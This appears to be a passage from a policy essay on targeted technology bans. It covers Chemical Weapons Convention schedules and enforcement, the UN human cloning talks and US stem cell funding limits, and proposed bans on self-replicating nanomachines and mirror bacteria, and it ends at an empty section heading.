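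The first change to the treaty's rules on Schedule 1 chemicals loosened them. Members originally had to notify the OPCW 30 days before sending any of these chemicals abroad, which was awkward for laboratories that needed tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish toxin, for diagnostic tests. A new paragraph, dated October 1999 in the consolidated text of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, lets a sender notify the OPCW at the time of shipment if the package contains no more than five milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use.

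Countries still trade the less restricted chemicals in large volumes. In 2023 they declared transfers of about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals, involving 59 countries, and about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals, involving 124. These figures do not measure how much trade the treaty prevented. The ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members matters much less now that only four countries remain outside the treaty. In 1997 the ban gave companies a reason to support membership. The main American chemical trade association lobbied for ratification and warned that staying out could cost up to $600 million a year in exports.

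British records go back to 1997 and offer a rough test of whether the treaty's burden drove companies away. Between 2004 and 2025, the number of organisations declaring large-scale production of unlisted organic chemicals fell from 142 to 66, and Schedule 3 declarations fell from 12 to none. Schedule 2 declarations rose from 11 to 19 in 2013 and then fell to nine. The number of organisations reporting smaller amounts of listed chemicals fell only from 281 to 253. The large falls among plants with light obligations point to causes other than the treaty, such as energy prices and foreign competition. If the treaty were responsible, one would expect the sharpest decline among Schedule 2 sites, which face more detailed declarations and more frequent visits. However, the numbers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 declarations are small, and the department does not explain the changes.

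There are few published estimates of what companies spend on compliance, and few studies comparing chemical research before and after 1997. However, when the Senate approved the treaty that year, it required the president to certify annually that the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals were not significantly harming lawful American business. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Impact of the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) is one of the resulting requests for comments from industry. These requests are better at finding direct costs, such as a lost contract, than a chilling effect, because a chemist who dropped an idea ten years ago probably will not respond. Even so, they are a cheap safeguard that other bans could copy.

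### Two attempts to extend the ban

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. The treaty already banned using it as a weapon, because it defines chemical weapons by purpose, but no schedule included it. In November 2019, members agreed by consensus to add four entries to Schedule 1, covering Novichok-type agents and another group of toxic chemicals. This was the first change to the schedules, and it took effect in June 2020.

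The four new entries put more toxic chemicals under the strictest rules, but members did not add the ingredients for making them. The effect on industry was probably small, because Schedule 1 is mainly for chemicals with little or no peaceful use.

The poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020 showed why the convention's definition of a chemical weapon matters more than its list of chemicals. The OPCW found that the nerve agent resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not itself on the list. The poisoning still breached the convention, and The Trench reports that 55 members issued a joint statement about it in 2021. If the convention had banned only listed substances, members would have had to keep adding entries after each attack, or write them so broadly that they covered useful chemicals.

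At the same conference, members narrowed the treaty's exception for law enforcement. Some governments had been interested in drugs that act on the central nervous system and could make a crowd or a hostage-taker unconscious. Russian forces pumped such a drug into a Moscow theatre in October 2002 to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died, most of them from its effects. On 1 December 2021 members decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that using these chemicals as aerosols does not count as law enforcement under the treaty.

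This extended the ban, and opponents, including Russia, objected that members had adopted it by majority vote rather than by amending the treaty. Volokh's warning that later decision-makers redraw the line applies here, but the members restricted the use of chemicals on people, not research or manufacture. Hospitals still use the same kinds of drugs as anaesthetics, and pharmaceutical companies may still make and study them. The change probably hurts police and military programmes that were developing aerosols to incapacitate people.

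### Is the ban too weak?

Many critics worry instead that the treaty is too narrow or that governments do not enforce it. Some gaps come from record-keeping. In the declarations for 2023, 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members were above the reporting threshold, and the figures for 567 of them showed discrepancies. Most of the discrepancies are probably clerical, given how many companies and customs offices supply the numbers, but they make it harder to notice a real diversion. About a quarter of the countries that submitted declarations that year missed the deadline.

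The treaty's strongest tool is the "challenge inspection", a short-notice inspection that any member can demand anywhere in another member's territory. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop one. No country has ever asked for one. After the Salisbury attack, Britain had the OPCW identify the poison but did not demand an inspection in Russia. Governments may fear that inspectors will find nothing and that the accused country will retaliate with a demand of its own.

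Syria is the convention's worst failure. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and the OPCW verified the destruction of more than 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But the Syrian government had hidden part of its programme and went on using chemical weapons. In January 2023, OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Chlorine is not on the convention's schedules, but the attack was still illegal because the convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Adding chlorine to the schedules would have created more paperwork for waterworks and would not have prevented the attack.

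President Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024, and the new government has let inspectors in. The OPCW (2026) reported that more than 100 places may have been involved in the programme and that its staff had visited 20 of them since March 2025. In August 2026 its staff verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

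Other cases are smaller or harder to settle. The treaty lets police use tear gas but forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. In 2024 two laboratories working for the OPCW found CS, a tear gas, in a grenade and soil that Ukraine had collected from a trench on the front line. The OPCW did not assign blame, because its visit was meant to identify the chemical.

Stricter rules for industry would have done little in any of these cases, because the governments were breaking existing prohibitions and other governments lacked the access or the will to stop them. Support for work on hidden weapons is also uncertain. Gregory Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

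## Human cloning at the United Nations and limits on stem cell research

Between 2001 and 2005, the members of the United Nations argued over whether a ban on human cloning could allow cloned embryos in the laboratory but forbid implanting them in a womb. This would have resembled the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a chemical's legality depends on its intended use. The members agreed that nobody should clone a baby, but they could not agree about embryos for medical research, and the talks ended without a treaty.

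To clone an animal, a technician replaces the nucleus of an egg cell with the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell. If the egg divides, it becomes an embryo with almost exactly the same genes as the body cell's donor. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep this way in 1996. In human reproductive cloning, a doctor would put such an embryo into a womb. In research cloning, which supporters call therapeutic cloning, scientists destroy the embryo within days to extract its stem cells, which can grow into any type of cell in the body. Researchers hoped to use these cells to replace damaged tissue.

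### A narrow treaty and a broad one

In 2001, France and Germany proposed a treaty that would ban only reproductive cloning. They left research cloning out because they thought a broader ban would fail, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning, the United Nations, and Beyond* (2003). That December, the General Assembly agreed without a vote to start work on a treaty, according to UN News' *Measures on terrorism, human cloning passed by General Assembly* (2001).

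By October 2002 the Assembly's legal committee had two rival drafts, and the United Nations' *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2002) sets out the arguments for each. France and Germany wanted to ban reproductive cloning first and address other forms immediately afterwards. Spain introduced a draft against all human cloning, with support from the United States and Costa Rica.

The case for the broad ban was mainly moral. Costa Rica's delegate argued that human life begins at conception, so research cloning creates people in order to destroy them. He also feared that a ban on only one kind of cloning would implicitly permit the other, since private citizens may do whatever the law does not forbid. In 2004 African delegates added that companies would pay poor women for the many eggs the research needed. Several countries thought adult stem cells, which doctors can take without harming an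 embryo, would bring the same medical benefits.

Supporters of the narrow ban wanted to act quickly. The fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panos Zavos had announced that the first cloned baby might arrive within a year or two, and a sect called the Raelians claimed that cloned pregnancies had already begun. Germany's delegate said that an "all or nothing" approach would help people like these. Liechtenstein's delegate said that many countries would refuse to sign a total ban and could become havens for unethical researchers. Under a narrow treaty, countries could still pass stricter laws at home. Germany already prohibited every form of human cloning, which gives its support for a narrow treaty some weight.

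Even the broad proposal was a targeted ban. Under Costa Rica's 2004 version, the Assembly would have affirmed that the treaty did not prohibit cloning techniques unrelated to human embryos, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Text Calls for Further Discussions on Human Cloning*. Scientists could still have cloned DNA, plants and animals.

### Could anyone enforce the narrow ban?

The United States also raised a practical objection in 2002, when its delegate argued that once researchers had cloned embryos, it would be "virtually impossible to control what was done with them". The Philippines made a fuller version of this argument in October 2004, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 12th meeting* (2005). Its delegate warned that research would perfect the technique needed to clone babies, and that laboratories would eventually hold millions of cloned embryos,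 with no regulation able to stop somebody from implanting at least one. The Vatican's representative also thought that a ban on one kind of cloning could not be enforced if the other were permitted, according to Catholic News Agency's *Vatican says no to cloning at UN assembly*.

This argument for extending the ban upstream, to the making of cloned embryos, resembles the reasoning of the American consultants who wanted a world authority to own every uranium mine. It has some force, because making a cloned embryo is difficult, whereas fertility clinics put embryos into wombs every day. A narrow ban therefore lets scientists lawfully work out the difficult step and relies on the police to prevent the easy one.

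But that step is also hard to conceal for long. A pregnancy lasts nine months, and a DNA test on the child and the suspected donor would show whether the child was a clone. An illegal birth could seriously wrong the child, but it would not endanger civilisation, so governments could accept some risk of a breach and punish any that occurred.

Britain outlawed reproductive cloning in 2001 and allowed research cloning under licence. Nobody has since produced credible evidence of a cloned baby in Britain or anywhere else. This counts in favour of the narrow ban, but less than it seems to, because no country has tested such a ban alongside a large research-cloning industry. Scientists never created the millions of cloned embryos that had been predicted. Human cloning proved so difficult that they did not extract stem cells from a cloned embryo until 2013, and by then they had another way of making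 similar cells.

### From a treaty to a declaration

The United Nations chronology *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning of Human Beings* records that in November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate until September 2005. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. France and Germany voted for the delay although it shelved their own proposal, probably because they feared that the committee would otherwise adopt the broad proposal. The United States and Costa Rica voted against it. A month later the full Assembly cut the delay to one year.

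The two camps still disagreed in 2004. On 19 November the committee avoided a vote on a treaty by agreeing to write a non-binding declaration, based on an Italian text. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) covers the final session in February 2005. Belgium tried to replace the clause on cloning and lost by 55 votes to 52, with 42 abstentions. The committee then approved the declaration by 71 to 35, with 43 abstentions.

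The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (United Nations, 2005). It asked countries to ban human cloning of every kind "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and with protecting human life. The American delegate presented this as a call to ban all human cloning. Russia's delegate also voted for the declaration, but hoped that countries would still allow research cloning. The declaration also asked for bans on genetic engineering that might be contrary to human dignity, a much wider subject than the one France and Germany had raised.

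Germany and France had begun the process, but Germany voted for the declaration and France voted against it. Spain, which had introduced the broad draft in 2002, voted against it after a change of government. Canada prohibited all human cloning at home but also voted against the declaration because it disliked how far the text had strayed from its original subject. Britain and Japan announced that their research policies would not change, and Belgium and China did not consider themselves bound.

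The demand for a broad ban stopped the narrow one from coming into force, so the narrow ban never had a chance to spread. The United States called a partial ban unacceptable, so it preferred no treaty to a narrow one. Volokh's voters behave in a similar way when they like the middle position least, although in his examples they end up with the strict law. The UN talks produced no binding rule, even against cloning babies, which every delegation opposed.

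If the United Nations had been a world authority that made binding decisions by majority vote, the resolution could have ended research cloning in Britain, China and Japan. It passed with 84 votes, from fewer than half of the organization's 191 members. Liechtenstein's warning about safe havens would no longer have applied, because no country could have stayed out. Some governments might have voted more cautiously if the result had bound them, but the resolution would have passed even if all 37 that abstained had voted against it.

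### American limits on stem cell funding

Meanwhile, the United States was restricting some embryo research at home. In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin was the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells. It used embryos left over from fertility treatment, and the company Geron helped pay for the work. Since 1995 Congress had barred federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos. In August 2000, however, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, decided it could fund work on cells that others had extracted. The incoming Bush administration put the resulting applications on hold.

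In August 2001 President Bush announced a compromise that allowed federal funding for research on existing stem cell lines, but not for creating or studying new ones. A line is a population of cells that descends from one embryo and keeps dividing in the laboratory. States, charities and companies could still fund work on new lines.

This was much milder than a ban, and it led to the first federal grants for human embryonic stem cells. But many scientists were disappointed because they had expected access to new lines. Most of the approved lines had been grown on mouse cells, which contaminated them and made them of little use for treating patients. Scientists who had federal money for the old lines and private money for new ones also had to keep two separate laboratories.

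The need for a second laboratory discouraged some researchers from doing lawful work. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who studied how stem cells become brain cells, told The Scientist (*Bush and Science at Loggerheads*) that he was "limiting my effort in this field" because private fundraising and a separate laboratory took so much time. This chilling effect came from the time and money required rather than from fear of punishment.

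### Measuring the shortfall

The economists Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured the effect on American science in *Growing Stem Cells*. They began with the papers that the NIH had listed in June 2001 as the foundations of the field. Sixteen of these were about human embryonic stem cells and appeared in a citation database. The economists counted the papers that cited those sixteen each year up to 2007, and sorted them by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States or abroad.

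A simple count of papers would not have shown the policy's effect, since science was spreading to other countries anyway. The study therefore compared stem cell research with a similar field that the policy left alone, RNA interference, which is a method of silencing genes. Both fields had produced an American breakthrough in 1998, scientists in 2001 thought them about equally important, and laboratories did not use both methods. It used the 51 core papers on RNA interference to estimate how American and foreign stem cell research might have developed without the policy.

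To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose that after 2001 the yearly number of American papers building on the stem cell discoveries doubled while the foreign number quadrupled, and that both tripled in RNA interference, the comparison field. The growth multiple for American stem cell papers would be half the foreign one, when the comparison field suggests that the two should have been equal, so the shortfall would be 50 per cent. The real calculation also allowed for the year and for the age of each core paper.

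Furman and colleagues put the overall shortfall at 35 to 40 per cent. In their more detailed model it was 51 per cent in 2001, nearly 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. The worst year was 2003, when American output was 40 per cent of the level the comparison implied. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant.

The policy announced in August 2001 can hardly explain the large drop that year, because a project takes roughly six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues suggest that scientists held back because the 2000 election had made future funding uncertain. If so, the chilling effect began before any new rule existed. But they cannot fully separate the effect of this uncertainty from that of the policy, or either from other influences on American research at the time.

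The economists also compared human embryonic stem cell research with other groups of papers. Ordinary papers from the same journals gave a similar pattern of decline and rebound, but with research on adult and animal stem cells, the American shortfall appeared only in 2002 and 2003. The economists distrust the second comparison because scientists who lost funding for human embryonic cells could easily have moved into those fields, which would have changed them too. That may be the right reason to reject it, but such moves would also have kept much of the effort within biology.

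The study has limits as evidence of spillover. It compares the United States with other countries, so the gap would widen if foreign governments spent more, as several did, and it does not measure how much knowledge the world lost. Its count also mixes research on new lines, which the government had chosen not to fund, with research on the approved lines, which it was willing to fund. Only a loss in research on the approved lines, or in privately funded work, would be spillover. The study still shows that a modest funding condition can be followed by a large fall in a field's output.

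### How American researchers recovered

Rich universities recovered best. Papers from the 25 leading American universities fell about 33 per cent short on average, compared with 46 per cent for other American institutions. The leading universities almost completely caught up after 2003, while the others recovered only partly.

Private money probably explains much of the difference. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept this research physically separate from federally funded work, and the separation required buildings and staff that a smaller university could not easily afford. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding for the field roughly matched public funding in the years after the policy.

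State governments acted more slowly. California, New York and several others promised money, but New Jersey was the first to distribute research grants, in December 2005. Even in 2007, scientists had received only a small part of the money the states had approved. State money therefore cannot have started a recovery visible in 2004, although it may have helped later.

American scientists also worked with colleagues abroad. Britain, Israel, Sweden and Singapore had more permissive rules, so colleagues there could do some experiments while the Americans did the rest at home. Papers by American authors alone fell most. Papers by American and foreign authors together fell in 2001 but showed no effect from the policy afterwards. Few laboratories anywhere knew how to grow these cells in 2001, so the Americans had few possible partners at first and more as the field grew.

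### A ban with no foreign outlet

If a world authority banned the same research, it could not continue in other countries. Private and state funding would also be forbidden, because a ban applies to the research itself, whoever funds it. The American shortfall shrank while all these alternatives existed, so its recovery is poor evidence that science would recover from a worldwide ban. The 59 per cent shortfall of 2002 and 2003 is not a reliable forecast either, since a ban would be harsher than a funding limit and would leave no other country for comparison.

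Foreign laboratories published papers that Americans could not, and they also kept the techniques in use, so American scientists had somebody to learn from once they found funding. Tokugawa Japan likewise caught up quickly in guns and ships because foreigners had kept building them. Under a global ban, cloning and stem cell skills could disappear as researchers retired, and lifting the ban would not immediately restore them.

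Scientists' one remaining option would be to find a lawful substitute. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones, and in 2007 his and other teams did the same with human cells. Making these "induced" stem cells requires no eggs or embryos. An authority that banned only research on embryos would leave this route open, but one that banned a capability, such as growing any human tissue from scratch, would outlaw the substitute as well. Some banned technologies may also have no substitute.

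How far a ban reached would also depend on the reason for it. Most embryonic stem cells came from leftover fertility embryos, so a ban on cloning alone would not have stopped American scientists from working with British or Israeli partners. But if an authority banned research cloning because, as Costa Rica argued, every embryo has full human rights, the same reason would cover leftover embryos. A ban based on the danger of cloned babies would not extend to them so easily.

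### The rules in 2026

No worldwide treaty on human cloning exists, and the 2005 declaration remains non-binding. The Council of Europe has a binding protocol against reproductive cloning, but it applies only to countries that have ratified it. Many other countries ban the practice in their own laws, an example of the convergence without a world authority that interested Hanson. The United States, which campaigned for a total ban abroad, has never passed a federal law against cloning. Research cloning was still lawful in its private sector when the Assembly voted, according to BioNews' *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

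Britain allows embryo research for up to 14 days after fertilisation, or until the first sign of a body axis appears if that comes sooner. Parliament set this limit in 1990, and most countries that permit embryo research have adopted it. For decades it hardly restricted research, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. Scientists can now do so, and they destroy embryos on the fourteenth day only because the law requires it, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages*.

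Progress has created pressure to loosen the 14-day limit on embryo research. Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), has asked the government to extend it to 28 days, partly to allow research on miscarriage and genetic conditions (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). The 14-day limit was still the law in 2026, and the HFEA's chief executive expected the Nuffield Council's report on the rule that autumn, according to minutes in the regulator's July meeting papers (HFEA, 2026).

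American policy has been moving the other way. President Obama lifted the Bush limits in 2009, which let scientists get federal money for work on newer lines, but in January 2026 the NIH stopped funding research that uses human fetal tissue from elective abortions. In *NIH Announces Shift Away from Human Fetal Tissue Research*, the agency's director, Bhattacharya, wrote that it would next look for ways to reduce or replace its reliance on embryonic stem cells. He gave the growing number of alternatives as a reason for both steps, so the method Yamanaka developed, which offered a way around the old limits, now helps to justify new ones. On 23 January the NIH (2026) asked the public which research could use induced or adult stem cells instead. It also paused approval of new embryonic lines during the review, according to NIH's *News & Announcements*. These measures apply only to NIH support,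 so companies, charities and states can still fund the work where state law allows it.

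## Self-replicating nanomachines and mirror-image bacteria

Nerve gas and cloned embryos do not multiply by themselves, so governments can survive a few breaches of a ban on either. If something could copy itself outside the laboratory, even one breach might be too many. Scientists have proposed bans on two such things. Nanobots would be robots about the size of a molecule that could build more of their own kind. Mirror bacteria would be microbes made entirely of molecules that are mirror images of those in ordinary life. Nobody has made either, so people have had to debate what the bans should cover before the technologies exist.

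### Joy's case against some kinds of knowledge

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in his Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology share a danger that earlier weapons lacked. A self-copying machine can multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once. The weapons of the twentieth century also required rare materials, closely guarded information or large-scale work. Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals. He thought people would reach this point through a series of small advances, each sensible in itself.

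Because these technologies need no scarce material like plutonium, a government can control them only by restricting what people know. Joy therefore proposed to hold back the most dangerous ones "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His models were the American decision to give up biological weapons and the later treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He wanted inspections and a code of conduct for scientists similar to the Hippocratic oath. He admitted that a ban is harder to verify when forbidden work looks like legitimate work, and he thought the two had been easier to separate in atomic energy than they would be in the new technologies. That comparison was discouraging, because the line drawn by the atomic consultants in 1946 had partly failed within days.

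Joy did not want a general halt. He insisted that he was not a Luddite, and he expected genetic engineering to bring treatments for most diseases. But his phrase "certain kinds of knowledge" could mean anything from a single recipe to a whole field, and the reply he got was mostly about that ambiguity.

### Kurzweil on how much to give up

Joy first became alarmed in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a book manuscript. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers and said that they differed only on the "granularity" of relinquishment. He thought giving up all technology was neither desirable nor feasible. He also considered it untenable to give up a whole field such as nanotechnology, because a long trend towards smaller devices leads to it and many projects with different aims are pursuing it, so there is no single programme for a government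 to close. He accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up only the dangerous part of a field.

Kurzweil also objected that broad relinquishment would deprive people with cancer and other diseases of treatments that come from the same fields. He thought that in a competitive world, giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. He added that the work would continue underground, out of reach of ethics and regulation, and that terrorists and other irresponsible people would then "have a monopoly on deadly expertise".

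Kurzweil's point about work going underground holds only if the work can be done in secret. A small group could hide work that needs only knowledge and a few ordinary tools, but it would probably get nowhere with work that needs thousands of specialists, published results and expensive equipment. Joy's fear and Kurzweil's objection that a ban would be hard to enforce both assume that a lone fanatic could build a nanobot. If it takes a large scientific community, a ban would be more effective, and there would be more time to write it well.

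Kurzweil also weakened his own position by approvingly quoting Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who argued that modern technology is a single system whose good parts people cannot keep without the bad. Kurzweil called Kaczynski deplorable but right about how entangled the benefits and risks are. If they are that entangled, fine-grained relinquishment should be difficult too. The best answer is that the entanglement lies mostly in knowledge and tools. Few legitimate technologies closely resemble a finished machine that can replicate in the natural environment, so a ban on the machine itself can leave the shared knowledge alone.

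Kurzweil argued that society can cope with self-copying things, citing computer viruses, which he reckoned did damage worth much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers. He expected a far more intense defence against anything deadly. But programmers improved defences against computer viruses by learning from each attack, and a user can reinstall a ruined machine, whereas nobody can learn that way from a replicator that needs to escape only once.

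### Machines that cannot copy themselves alone

Kurzweil's example of fine-grained relinquishment came from the Foresight Institute, which the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had founded. A workshop drafted the institute's guidelines in 1999. Their central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They also recommend ways to prevent this, such as making a machine depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or having it stop working on a set date. Another is to encrypt its instructions so that any copying error would turn them into nonsense, which would prevent the machine from evolving.

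Kurzweil suggested a further ban, on self-copying machines that contain their own instructions. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle had designed an alternative called the broadcast architecture. A living cell carries both the machinery for making a copy and, in its DNA, the instructions. Merkle's machines would carry only the machinery, and a central computer would send them each instruction as they worked. Switching off the computer would stop them all from building. A machine out of range could not reproduce, and since it stored no instructions, it could not pass on mutated ones. Kurzweil noted that ordinary biology cannot work like this, and he saw this as one way nanotechnology could be safer than biotechnology.

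The broadcast architecture protects against accidents much better than against malice, because an engineer who could build such a machine could presumably also build one that stores its own instructions. Kurzweil accepted that guidelines would not be enough, so even with a narrower ban he wanted regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance. He mentioned the FBI's system for reading e-mail as a sign of the disputes to come.

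In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in the journal Nanotechnology. Early proposals, including Drexler's own, had involved swarms of tiny free-moving machines that would first copy themselves and then build things. Phoenix and Drexler argued that such machines are unnecessary, because production can grow exponentially if a factory can make the parts of another factory, much as machine tools make machine tools. Their "nanofactory" would hold its molecular machines in fixed positions and feed them prepared chemicals. It could not move, live off natural materials or mutate. A free replicator would have to fit a means of movement, equipment for processing raw materials and a full set of instructions into a tiny body, which would make it harder to design and less productive.

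Phoenix and Drexler concluded that governments could and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous free replicator. If they were right about the nanofactory, this is about as good as a targeted ban can get, because other machines could do anything useful that a free replicator could do, and do it better. But the ban would address only the smaller part of the danger, because it would not cover nanotechnology-based weapons, which they thought would be easier to build than runaway replicators and more likely to attract funding.

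Fear of replicators may have discouraged lawful research even without a ban. Drexler complained the same year that the people who ran American nanotechnology funding worried that public alarm would threaten their budgets, and so tried to define the field to exclude his molecular factories. But Drexler was arguing for his own research programme, and the Nobel prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley had told him publicly that the machines were physically impossible. Funders who agreed with Smalley had reason enough to spend the money elsewhere.

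### A mirror image of life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands, a property chemists call chirality. With few exceptions, life builds DNA and RNA only from "right-handed" units and proteins only from "left-handed" amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of these molecules at once, so a mirror bacterium could only be made in a laboratory.

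In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries asked that nobody create mirror bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024), published in Science, reports that most of them had initially doubted the danger and that some had hoped to create mirror bacteria. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a University of Minnesota geneticist who had worked on mirror molecules as a step towards such a cell describes the change of mind. Specialists on the project had each solved their own part of the problem, and none was trained to ask how the finished organism would affect a forest or a lung.

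Mirror bacteria might evade the immune system, which recognises many invaders by the shape of their molecules. Enzymes normally cut an invader's proteins into pieces that the body displays to immune cells. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably provoke antibodies. Bacteria often enter through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy body clears them, but it might not clear mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria might therefore need no special adaptation to infect a species, so they could infect an unusually wide range of animals and perhaps plants.

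Outside the body, viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble using some food because most nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for them, but some common bacteria can live on simple nutrients that have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They presented this as a plausible outcome that nobody had yet given good reason to dismiss, and asked for evidence against it.

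Adamala and colleagues also rejected the kind of safeguard that the Foresight guidelines rely on. Biologists could make a mirror bacterium dependent on a substance that does not exist in nature, like a nanobot's artificial vitamin. Adamala and colleagues argued that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard by accident, and that somebody else could remove it on purpose or repeat the work without it. They therefore opposed creating any mirror organisms, even contained ones, whereas the Foresight rule forbade only replicators that could breed in the wild. Their proposal applies at an earlier stage because a single failure could be irreversible, which is the reason Bostrom's argument about policing would predict.

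### The molecules worth keeping

The ban would sacrifice few benefits if it covered only the organism. Mirror bacteria might help to manufacture mirror molecules, but Adamala and colleagues pointed out that chemists can make those in other ways. The molecules are valuable as drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly, so a dose can last much longer, and because they provoke a milder immune response. Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in Hangzhou, reported in Nature (2025) that dozens of them are under development as drug candidates for cancer, infections and other diseases. Zhu also listed calorie-free sweeteners, long-lasting data storage in mirror DNA, and enzymes that would break down plastic waste without quickly decaying themselves.

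The same quality that makes a mirror drug useful would make a mirror bacterium dangerous, and both depend on the same chemistry. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 signatories and co-founder of a company that works on mirror proteins, still thinks the debate is easier than most. Mirror molecules are "very useful and not very dangerous", he told BBC Science Focus in *"Mirror life is a very, very bad idea"* (2026), and mirror bacteria are the reverse. The difficulty is deciding when a set of harmless parts has become too much like an organism.

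Adamala and colleagues made explicit exceptions, recommending no new restrictions on mirror proteins, DNA and RNA for research and medicine. They also wanted work on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness to continue, though they claimed only that "much" of it does not directly help anyone make a mirror bacterium.

### How sure is the danger?

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that mirror bacteria would be especially dangerous. He told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He added that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. He expects drug-resistant germs to be a much greater threat. Other scientists have suggested that the immune system might recognise a mirror bacterium by its coat of sugars, since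 sugars in known life vary more in handedness than proteins do.

Perrin's points about immunity are a reason to run experiments, many of which scientists can do with isolated molecules, without making anything close to a cell. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such work. Perrin's point about antibiotics is weaker because it deals with patients. Adamala and colleagues had already allowed that medicines might protect some people, and they feared mainly for crops, wildlife and soils, which nobody could treat that way. The question of immunity matters most because much of the reason for a ban would disappear if animals turned out to fight off mirror bacteria about as well as ordinary ones. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the American research institute RAND, that mirror life is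 ten to 30 years away, if it comes at all. That would leave time for the experiments.

### Where to stop on the way

Everyone in this dispute seems to oppose making a dangerous mirror organism, but they disagree about which steps toward one to forbid. Much of the argument concerns the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the large molecular machines that read genetic instructions and assemble proteins, and every cell needs them. A mirror ribosome would assemble mirror proteins. It would not itself be alive, but a mirror cell would need ribosomes of this kind to live.

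Zhu has been trying to make a simplified one since 2016 and says success is still years away. He expects it to speed up drug discovery greatly, because it could produce large numbers of mirror molecules for testing. He thinks such a tool is still very far from an organism. His laboratory took nearly four years to make one long fragment of a mirror protein, and a cell contains hundreds or thousands of different parts, many of which nobody has yet described. Biologists cannot yet build even an ordinary self-copying cell from ready-made natural parts.

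His wider objection was that if a possibility this remote justifies a moratorium on basic research, the same reasoning would justify precautionary rules against many other dangers in biotechnology, chemistry, physics and computer science. He compared such a moratorium to banning alternating current long before anyone had electrified a city. However, the 38 signatories gave a narrower reason than remote danger, since few lines of research lead to something that copies itself and that the natural world may be unable to stop.

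Zhu proposed instead that governments write rules against harmful mirror organisms once somebody assembles an ordinary self-copying cell from natural parts. He thinks this would leave enough time because a mirror cell would be much harder to make. He also wants scientists to judge synthetic molecules and organisms by their risks, whatever their handedness. This approach would cover more research than the ban others want but restrict it less. Zhu has an interest in the outcome because his laboratory is working towards the step they want to forbid, but he also knows better than most how hard that step is.

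In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), Kalra, Crawford and colleagues at RAND reject the plan to watch and adapt. They argue that there are few reliable warning signs, and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Zhu's checkpoint is a clear warning sign, but whether it comes early enough depends on how quickly the mirror version could follow, which nobody knows.

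### Five places to draw a line

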